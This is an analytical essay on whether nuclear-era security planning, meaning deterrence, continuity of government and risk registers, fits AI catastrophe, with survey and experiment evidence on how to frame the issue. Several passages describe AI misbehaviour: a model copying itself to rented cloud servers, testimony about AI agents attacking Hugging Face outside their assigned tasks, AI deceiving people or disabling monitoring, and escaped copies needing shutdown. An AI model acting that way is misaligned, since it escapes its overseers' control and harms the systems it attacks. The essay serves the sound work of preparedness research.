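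Switzerland shows that a democracy can protect its population if it has the will. A 1963 law required shelters in new buildings, and the country eventually had a shelter place for every resident. The building rules put much of the cost on property owners, so the programme did not need a large new budget every year. Switzerland also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which made shelters more attractive.

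The American pattern has continued. FEMA closed the division that helped individuals and communities prepare for disasters in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026). Nevada OEM expected federal reforms to stress continuity of government while making it harder for states to qualify for disaster aid. The Trump administration would deny neglecting the public, since it holds that states, localities and individuals manage preparedness best, but the division it closed was there to help people prepare.

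### What the spending protects

Deterrence is meant to lower the chance of catastrophe, continuity planning to preserve the state, and civil defence to keep people alive. An example with invented numbers shows how much these aims differ. Suppose a country faces a 1% annual chance of a nuclear war that would kill 200 million of its people and destroy its government.

| Programme | Chance of war within 50 years | Expected deaths | Does the government survive a war? |
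| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.5% | 79 million | No |
| Deterrence that halves the annual chance | 22.2% | 44 million | No |
| Continuity planning that works perfectly | 39.5% | 79 million | Yes |
| Shelters that halve the death toll | 39.5% | 40 million | No |

Perfect continuity planning saves nobody in this example, but in practice it would probably save some people, because a working government could distribute food and medicine after an attack. It also supports deterrence, because an enemy that could prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders in Washington would have a strong reason to try, and a reliable line of succession removes that reason. This military value may explain why continuity planning fared better than shelters, but much of the continuity budget is secret, so nobody outside government can compare the two precisely.

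Some measures that might lower the chance of war have also made little progress. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), the political scientist Matthew Rendall points out that governments have not taken their nuclear arsenals off high alert, a step that would give leaders more time to recognize a false alarm. Military planners can object that a country might have to put its missiles back on alert during a crisis, which could look like preparation for an attack. But the contrast with the $946 billion suggests that the planning system gives more weight to the ability to retaliate than to the total risk of nuclear war.

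### The lock-in argument

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (January 2026) makes the more basic objection that relying on deterrence is a case of Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons, the neglect of disasters too rare to learn from. People generally believe that nuclear weapons make major war less frequent, but a war that did come would be far worse. Each generation gets most of the benefit of the lower chance of war, while much of the expected damage falls on other countries and later generations.

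Suppose a world without nuclear weapons has a 2% chance each year of a great-power war that kills 50 million people. That is close to Rendall's historical figure of about two such wars per century. Suppose nuclear weapons reduce the annual chance to 0.2% but raise the death toll to 2 billion. The chance of war during a four-year term falls from 7.8% to 0.8%, so a president could truthfully claim to have made war much less likely. But expected deaths over the term rise from about 4 million to about 16 million.

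With these numbers, a short horizon alone cannot explain the choice, because deterrence is expected to kill more people than it saves even within one term. A president would have to count fewer than a quarter of the nuclear war's victims to think that deterrence saved lives. Rendall suggests why people might undercount them. In one experiment, participants judged a war that killed eight times as many people to be only twice as large. Many of the victims would also live in other countries or be born after the decision was made. For this reason, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term the philosopher Stephen Gardiner had used for fossil fuels.

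Survey evidence supports part of this account. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of experiencing the effects of a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. Yet in mid-2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation the country's most serious problem by a wide margin. In Russia, between 75% and 80% of respondents to surveys in 2015, 2016 and 2018 said a war with NATO would lead to human extinction.

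Howard Schuman and colleagues found the same gap between fear and priority in the 1980s and asked Americans to explain it. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts mattered now. Some also said they could do nothing about nuclear war. At the University of New Hampshire, 44% of one group of students thought nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not. Only 12% took part in any activity related to the arms race, although more than half were involved in other causes.

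These figures probably overstate how much people worry from day to day. Rendall notes that a pollster's question can provoke anxiety. In one European survey, 39% of respondents at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80% said the prospect frightened them at least somewhat. The 2018 American answers may also reflect fear of terrorism.

The surveys give little reason to expect fear to lead to prevention. Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping nuclear weapons, because they regard other countries as the danger. Many Americans and Russians would like every country to disarm but doubt that it is feasible. But a leader can act on this fear. Rendall's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose offers to the West came partly from Soviet economic trouble and partly from deep concern about nuclear war.

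Lock-in makes such a change harder over time. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* connects it to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects. Governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan while arsenals were tiny, and they now have alliances, industries and military careers built around nuclear weapons. Walker (2020) studies this resistance to change as "embeddedness". Each new missile with a working life of several decades adds to the lock-in.

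Rendall also thinks the early sense of emergency has worn off. In the first decades after Hiroshima, people widely saw nuclear weapons as a threat to the planet, but the danger now seems normal. Security institutions kept their budgets and routines after much of the fear had gone. That is useful if the routines reduce the danger, but it also means an arrangement adopted in an emergency can continue long after most people have stopped asking whether it is wise.

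### Whether deterrence has kept the peace

Defenders of deterrence can point to more than eighty years without a nuclear war or another world war. Before nuclear deterrence, two world wars within about thirty years killed tens of millions of people. Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman, two prominent scholars of nuclear strategy, took the absence of nuclear conflict as evidence that deterrence is reliable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues partly credit mutual assured destruction with preventing nuclear annihilation, but they also say that the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how close it came.

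This reply is serious because the earlier example depends heavily on how much deterrence reduces the chance of war. At an annual risk of 0.2%, deterrence lost more lives than it saved on average. It breaks even at 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000 a year, and saves lives at 0.02%. Rendall thinks the real annual risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, but that range is wide enough for deterrence to either save or lose lives overall.

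The long peace is not very strong evidence either way. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1%, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 44%; if it were 0.05%, the chance would be 96%. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one. Luck could also account for the absence of a world war. If the annual chance of a great-power war were 2%, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be about 19%.

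Rendall argues that even a small annual risk makes catastrophe nearly certain eventually. That holds if the risk stays the same, but governments may be able to reduce it. If a 1% annual risk halved every ten years, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Rendall accepts that lasting peace or new technology could solve the problem, and wants governments to fund research into such solutions. He also suggests smaller or differently designed arsenals less likely to cause a nuclear winter, as well as food stockpiles and refuges in case deterrence fails.

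*Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, an earlier paper by Rendall, makes a moral objection to nuclear deterrence that does not depend on deterrence failing soon. If the optimists are wrong about deterrence, relying on it is foolish. If they are right, people alive today are less likely to die in a nuclear war, but some later generation has to live with the ruins. Defenders can answer that later generations also benefit by inheriting a world that has avoided a third world war. This answer is most convincing if governments use the time deterrence gives them to make nuclear war less likely, but the United States has spent far more on replacing its weapons than on reducing that risk.

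## Whether security planning methods fit AI catastrophe

Nuclear planners could study two bombed cities and hundreds of test explosions, and they knew which country they were planning against. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so planners have no comparable record. Security institutions can prepare for such an event in two main ways. They can rank dangers by likelihood and impact, or identify abilities that would help in many different crises, however likely each one is.

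### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Britain introduced a public National Security Risk Assessment in 2010. According to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials gave the most weight to dangers that were both likely and damaging, then sorted the most important ones into three tiers. Local planners use the same approach. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers an English county, has five levels of impact and five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Dangers with a one-in-600 chance and a one-in-a-million chance both fall in the lowest band. The impact scale stops at "very high", so a disaster that ruined the county would score the same as one that ended civilization.

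British civil servants have often looked less far ahead than ministers when assessing risks, even though they stay in government longer. Lord Clement-Jones, who sat on a House of Lords committee on risk planning, said in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that officials had rarely thought more than two years ahead, although the 2010 method was supposed to cover twenty. If the annual risk is small and steady, an official who looks two years ahead counts about half as much of it as a politician who cares about nothing beyond a four-year term.

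AI also fits the British categories badly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. The likelihood limit probably matters less for AI, since some forecasts put the risk well above it. The British register also treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, so it has no entry for a sudden loss of control.

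Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, draws nine lessons from the British system's limitations but still thinks it useful to weigh severity against likelihood. The Lords' Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) later asked him which flaws were most serious. He began with political incentives. Ministers add risks to the list or widen the categories because they don't want to be caught out by a disaster. The 2015 list, for example, included "instability overseas", which could cover almost anything. Ministers also avoid naming powerful countries as threats in a public document.

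Blagden's other main complaints were that the categories are too broad and overlap. "Terrorism" could mean a single murder or a nuclear attack on a city. Planners might also put war in the top tier and nuclear attack in the second, even though a nuclear attack is one of the worst things a war could lead to. An entry for "AI" would have both problems, because it could cover anything from fraud to human extinction, and AI might cause harm through a pandemic or cyberattack that already has its own entry.

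The rankings are also fragile. Nick Wilson and a co-author found that changing the assumptions behind a national risk assessment changed the order of the risks in seven of eight analyses. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton drew on interviews with twelve civil servants and concluded that the British assessment neglects risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* recommended giving less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness.

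Even a high ranking may not lead to good preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

### Planning by capability

Simon Harwood, a defence researcher who gave evidence alongside Blagden, suggested that planners start with the effects of a disaster. An enemy weapon or a solar storm could knock out navigation satellites, and either way banks and card payments would fail. A country that can keep payments running without satellites is ready for both. Capability-based planning extends this reasoning to many kinds of crisis. Mengesha and colleagues from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce have tried to apply it to AI.

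Planners start by choosing scenarios from four areas: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each area, they pick three either-or questions and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers. If several scenarios fit, they use the most severe one. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun improving themselves. Working through every combination makes planners consider some they might otherwise overlook.

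The team then lists 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, and rates how useful each would be in each scenario. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. A government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it had to make cloud companies shut the servers down. The ratings below are invented to show how the scoring works.

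| Capability | Does the crisis call for it? | Could a government improvise it in time? | Would the response fail without it? | Effectiveness (1–3) | Harm to others (1–3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put one agency in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Make cloud companies cut off the copies | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | No | – | – | – | – |

The government then chooses a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without doing severe harm, so the first two capabilities would each gain a point here. A government that wanted only decisive measures would count the cut-off but not the lead agency. One that refused to burden anyone else, such as the cloud companies' other customers, would count the lead agency but not the cut-off. None of these rules requires an estimate of how likely the model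 is to escape.

The team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far, each at most twice, and treats the results as illustrations. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries did best under most rules. But mobilizing institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. Loss of control was the hardest crisis to improvise for. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could put together at short notice was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber threats.

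Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with only half of them might be little better off than one with none. This is a problem because politicians with short horizons may be willing to pay for a programme in stages but want each stage to show a benefit. The team's first recommendations are easier to justify to these politicians because choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies would cost very little.

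This method avoids forecasting each scenario, but planners still have to judge what to prepare for. If every scenario counts equally, a set with many cyberattacks will favour defences against them. FEMA used 15 scenarios to build a national list of capabilities in the 2000s, and 12 of them involved terrorism. The scenarios kept shaping the list long after the main threats had changed. The method also doesn't determine how much a finance ministry should spend or when, so AI preparedness would still have to compete with hospitals for money.

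### What governments have done

Britain already has some of the processes needed for this kind of planning. In 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed the country's 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, brought in a red team to look for weaknesses. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out what each department would need to do in an AI crisis.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a one-day workshop in March 2025 for about thirty officials, researchers and people from industry. One of its scenarios was a superintelligence that nobody could control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the overall finding was that governments must prepare for possible AGI or superintelligence within five years. The workshop produced recommendations but did not commit the Canadian government to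 any policy.

The United States has gone further and written such planning into law through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the secretary of homeland security, working with the head of FEMA, to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next thirty years. The assessment must cover "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, so it applies even when there is no enemy. Thirty years is far longer than any president's term, but after the first report, due in December 2023, the secretary only has to produce one every ten years.

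The law also requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, local governments can barely function and the armed forces cannot do much to help. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise. Such planning is closer to civil defence than to continuity of government, and Congress treated it much as it had treated civil defence before. The Act set aside no money, and the U.S. Code gives the secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

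The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 1 in 15,000 but gave no figure for AI, because no AI catastrophe had happened and they would have had little confidence in experts' guesses. They also thought that ranking such different dangers by probability would hide more than it revealed, so they described how each disaster might unfold and where people could intervene.

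Willis and colleagues list several ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including pausing development until safety protocols are in place. But they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. In the same part of their table, they recommend stockpiling food and arranging continuity of government for nuclear war. They even mention stratospheric tents as an untested way to contain material from a supervolcano. Uncertainty is a weak reason to have no response plan for AI, since planners could prepare for several different outcomes.

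Two of the RAND researchers, Benjamin Boudreaux and Nidhi Kalra, seem to have reached a similar view. In October 2025 they and two colleagues published an outline for responding to loss of control. An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), urges governments to protect model weights and calls for stronger safety cultures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for early signs of an attack. It proposes seven indicators, including AI systems that deceive people or secretly pursue goals of their own.

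RAND also runs exercises in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers during an AI crisis. These exercises may improve officials' judgment, but a research organization cannot give an agency a budget or the power to shut down a server. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) tries to make preparation more attractive by presenting resilience as part of competing successfully in AI.

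Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, testified at a hearing on AI held by the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management on 30 September 2026. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes an attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said the agents knew this was outside their assigned tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, got only six days on site to investigate and could examine only one of several such incidents. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028, five years before the next report under the 2022 Act is due.

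Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency from AI companies. He also wanted to reduce the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development, for example from about half to 10%. Both measures are meant to prevent a disaster. FEMA has no obvious way to carry out either, so Congress or another part of the government would need to act.

California's incident-reporting law is already in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such laws rely on someone in government being able to contain an incident and trace its cause. If the agency that receives a report can't do this, the report will mainly help investigators afterwards.

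### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that private companies build most AI, that software is hard to monitor, and that AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz thinks these differences matter less than critics suppose. Nuclear history can provide concepts for discussing AI, show which mistakes to avoid, and make ambitious proposals seem worth considering, even if nobody copies a nuclear policy.

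One of those warnings applies to Aschenbrenner's plan. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that important ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. A country that put off safety work until it was close to powerful AI might therefore have very little time for it.

Hatz's defence works better for researchers looking for ideas than for officials who want to reuse a particular method, because the method will carry over only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that make the method work.

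Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds them useful for showing how much power a few people hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But a nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear command systems are built to control a single decision by a public official, whereas with AI the first decision may be made by a company and later ones by thousands of users.

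Deterrence also works only on actors that respond to threats. A government can threaten a rival state, or perhaps a reckless company, but threats cannot prevent an honest mistake. Nobody knows whether an AI system with goals of its own would respond to them. The threat of retaliation is therefore a poor defence against loss of control, although it might discourage people from taking the risks that lead to it.

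Planning against what an opponent could do, whatever the odds of an attack, applies to AI much better. Regulators could test whether a model can copy itself or disable its monitoring, and require protection if it can, even if they think it unlikely to do so. This would let them take AI catastrophe seriously without estimating its probability. It could also lead to exaggeration of the threat, as it did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

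Nuclear planning does not prepare officials for the difficulty of containing software. A country can lose most of its warheads and still deter an attack, but containing an escaped model may require stopping every copy. If each shutdown has a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 20 copies is 82%, and the chance of stopping all 100 is 37%. The largest models need many advanced chips, which limits where they can run, but a smaller model could be hidden in many more places.

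Chips are also the closest AI equivalent to uranium. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks that if inspectors concentrate on chips, they could make verifying AI agreements no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, according to other work in the review. Chip controls are also much less effective once someone has released a trained model's weights.

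Continuity planning suits AI catastrophe better than deterrence does because it protects essential functions whatever disrupts them, including a faulty AI system. But the usual remedies would need to change. A backup office doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty AI system as the headquarters, so agencies would need a different system or staff who could do the work by hand.

Continuity plans might make an emergency shutdown easier to order. Unlike taking a missile off alert, turning off a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices. Officials would be more willing to turn it off if those services could manage without it. Many of these services are private, so plans that covered only government agencies would miss them.

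All of this assumes that people can eventually regain control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Emergency powers, shutdown orders and backup systems could help with the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing immediately in resilience that restricts what an AI system could attack, because no response would work after control was lost.

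## Whether a security framing persuades the public and officials

Preparing for an AI crisis takes money and legal powers, and supporters of a security framing expect it to help persuade voters, legislators or officials to provide them. Researchers can test this by showing different messages to similar groups of people and comparing their answers. Some of the most detailed experiments on security messages concern corruption and climate change, but they are relevant to how frightening a warning about AI should be.

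### Fear with and without a remedy

McGillen (2021), in *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, reports four online experiments. For the largest, he recruited 900 people to read a mock newspaper article that presented corruption in other countries as a security threat to the United States. He chose corruption because few people were likely to have firm views on whether it threatens security. Everyone read the same description of the danger. Half then read that the United States could help reformers abroad, and the other half that spending on such efforts seldom achieves much.

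Participants rated their fear from 1 to 7 before reading and after each of four passages. In the group that read about a workable remedy, average fear rose from 1.4 to 2.4 and then fell to 1.6. In the other group, it rose from 1.2 to 2.3 and fell only to 1.9. Among the 833 people left after McGillen removed careless and inconsistent answers, those who had read about a remedy rated the threat at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 for the others, even though the danger was the same.

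People who read that little would work against the danger were also more likely to feel manipulated by the article, and they found it less fair and convincing. McGillen's explanation is that fear is unpleasant, and people who see no way to remove the danger can still feel better by rejecting the message.

The 0.8-point difference is modest, since individual ratings typically varied by about two points around each group's average. The fear was also mild, with an average peak of less than 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so a terrifying message might work differently.

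The evidence on support for government action is less direct. People's peak fear did not predict their support once McGillen accounted for their other beliefs. Support depended more on how severe they thought the threat was and whether they thought the American government could reduce it. Among people who read about a remedy, those whose fear rose and fell more were also more supportive. But McGillen could not assign people a particular pattern of fear, so something else may explain the link. People who already trusted the government, for instance, may have been both easier to reassure and more willing to back its plans.

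The other three experiments dealt with what McGillen calls existential fear, the fear that comes from thinking about one's own death. Terror management theory, a school of psychology, predicts that reminders of death make people hold more firmly to their existing beliefs. If so, a warning that describes many deaths could strengthen the doubts of the sceptics it was meant to persuade.

| Participants | What they read or wrote | Result |
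| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 US residents | An article on deaths from climate change, an article on its economic costs, or a neutral text | No difference in how readily they thought of death |
| 300 Americans | The same three texts | No difference in how dogmatic they were |
| 200 Americans sceptical about climate change | A few sentences on their own death or on public shame, followed by an article presenting climate change as a security threat | Those who wrote about death rated the threat higher, at 2.9 out of 10 against 2.1, but did not support action more |

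McGillen measured thoughts of death with unfinished words such as "COFF_ _", which a person can complete as "coffee" or "coffin". He found an effect only among the climate sceptics, and it was the opposite of what the theory predicts. He ran the experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic, when death may already have been on everyone's mind. The theory is also in doubt because a project involving 21 laboratories and about 2,200 participants failed to reproduce its main effect.

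### What this implies for warnings of extinction

None of these experiments asked people to imagine human extinction. People who think about their own death can still take comfort in expecting their children and country to survive, but extinction would rule that out. So McGillen's results don't show that warnings of extinction fail to persuade. They suggest that a warning will be more convincing if it comes with a remedy people believe in.

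People who warn about loss of control may struggle to propose a remedy that seems both sufficient and realistic. An international halt to AI development would be sufficient, but many readers may doubt that governments would agree to one. Safety tests before release are more realistic, but they may seem too small for a danger that could kill everyone. In either case, readers might decide that the warning is exaggerated.

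The national framing has an easier remedy. "Stay ahead of China" sounds achievable because a government can visibly build data centres and fund military AI. If belief in the remedy matters as much as McGillen's results suggest, the national framing could persuade more people, even though its remedy might do nothing about loss of control.

McGillen's participants read one article for a few minutes, and nobody argued against it. A campaign about AI would face opponents, and many people already have opinions about the subject.

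### Messages about an AI arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about AI itself in an experiment published in 2019. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), they told Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read one of three short news articles.

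- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms-race article warned that the competition could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

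All 2,000 participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

Only the arms-race article had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment. The size of that effect is much less clear. GovAI reports a 27% reduction but does not explain whether this means percentage points, a proportional fall or 27% of a point on the agreement scale. Its appendix of detailed figures, *Additional data analysis results*, contains no estimate of the effect.

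The experiment doesn't establish that appeals to humanity fail, because the arms-race and common-humanity articles both warned of catastrophic war. The difference in their effects could have come from the wording, or from what people thought of Musk and Hawking. The nationalist article may have changed little because everyone, including the comparison group, had just read about an arms race. None of the articles described AI escaping human control, so the experiment did not test the version of the humanity framing that matters most for AI catastrophe.

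Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. The correlation between their support for the two was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that support for one always goes with opposition to the other. It was slightly stronger, at −0.12, among those who read the arms-race article. GovAI concluded that people who want to warn about an arms race need to explain that military investment could make cooperation harder.

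Public opinion may have changed considerably since then. In the same survey, Americans rated harm from AI among the least likely and least damaging of 15 global risks, well behind cyberattacks and natural disasters. They also trusted the military more than the civilian government to develop AI in the public interest (average scores of 1.56 and 1.16). If that is still true, a security framing could help by giving the work to an institution that people trust more, regardless of how it affected their view of the danger.

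Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, used surveys and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel, and found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when their country faced an adversary in a technology competition. They also reacted hawkishly to threats even when much better defences protected them from violence. These findings support the idea that a security framing can get people to accept sacrifices. But people accepted these sacrifices to compete with an adversary, and they might be less willing to do so for a safety rule that slowed their own country down.

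Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people respond to different policies rather than different messages. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, government or company control, and national or international rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation, and the result was much the same for AI in warfare as for AI at work.

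The preference for safety was weaker in China and not statistically significant there. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The two countries whose agreement matters most for controlling frontier AI were therefore the least enthusiastic about international rules. People who saw AI as risky cared more about safety, but this doesn't show that frightening others would make them care more.

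### Leading in AI or making it safe

American polls seem to conflict on whether the public would rather have safe AI or be ahead of China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that spring. Asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, 72% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, and 37% gave a 10. Concern about China taking the lead was about as high.

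Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. The share who considered it extremely or very important was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and among people aged 65 and over (56%) than those under 30 (26%).

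Polls that ask people to choose between stricter AI rules and a lead over China give a different impression. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them chose it than opposed it.

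Differences in the questions explain much of the apparent conflict. RAND and Pew asked about leadership without mentioning any tradeoff, so people could call it important and still care more about safety. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 30 put leading in AI first, 40 value both but put strict rules first, and 30 care only about strict rules. Then 70 will agree that leading is important, but 70 will also pick strict rules if a pollster makes them choose. Change Research found a similar pattern in a March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, in which majorities wanted to keep America's lead and also preferred stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive.

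RAND's survey does not fully support its conclusion that the public appears to see winning the AI race as a top national priority, because RAND did not ask people to compare it with any other priority. Support for American leadership was 72% in the RAND survey and 43% in the later Pew survey, but this may not mean that support fell, because the two surveys counted it differently. RAND's figure includes everyone who answered above the middle of a numerical scale, while Pew's leaves out people who answered "somewhat important". Including them raises Pew's figure to 77%.

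The wording of a forced choice can also favour one side. Change Research asked about "potentially" losing the lead, and voters may have pictured less successful technology companies, whereas Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks worry about military domination. A question that described military defeat might well get a different answer, as might one that explained how a lack of rules could lead to extinction.

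In a poll that TIME reported in 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower and more careful AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people who chose it may have wanted slower development, better protection from enemies, or both.

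That is weak evidence about how much voters want to slow down, but it is encouraging for advocates of security-based safety rules. People do not seem to assume that national security requires speed. In the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

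The national framing still has an advantage with the public. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. RAND found that people who knew more about AI were no more worried than others about China leading in AI, and concluded that the worry came from broader views of China. A politician can therefore appeal to this rivalry without explaining AI, while someone who warns about loss of control first has to explain how people could lose control of a machine they built.

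### What security practitioners believe

Surveys of the public are a poor guide to the views of people who would run a security programme for AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were working or had worked for the US government, and the median length of service was ten years. Respondents included retired generals, diplomats, intelligence leaders and former National Security Council staff.

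The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, though the most common answer was between 1% and 5%. Most put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years below 1%.

Respondents were also asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Roughly a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

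Of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed. The 61% combines 45% whose estimate was in a higher range than their limit and 16% whose estimate was in the same range. The researchers write at one point that most experts placed the risk above their limit, but the figures show this for only 45%.

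Even so, it is remarkable that about twenty-five security practitioners thought their country was running a greater risk of mass death than its AI leadership could justify.

Their ranking of threats looks more conventional. When they chose the three greatest threats from AI to American national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems, with 39% each.

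Practitioners who worry about enemies may also be worrying about AI catastrophe, since an AI-designed biological weapon could cause one. The question also invited people to think about foreign adversaries by asking about threats to the United States. Loss of control might have ranked higher if the question had asked about threats to humanity.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents may have interpreted "outside human control" very differently. One might count a model that escapes for an afternoon, while another might count only a permanent takeover. This could explain why so many expected a loss of control but thought extinction very unlikely.

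On speed versus safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety to some degree, and 29% favoured speed to some degree. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the result as slightly skewed toward caution, but the two sides differ by about three people. Few were at the extremes, with 12% strongly for safety and 2% strongly for speed. Respondents agreed more about what to build, since only 10% wanted to prioritize AI that was both highly autonomous and general-purpose.

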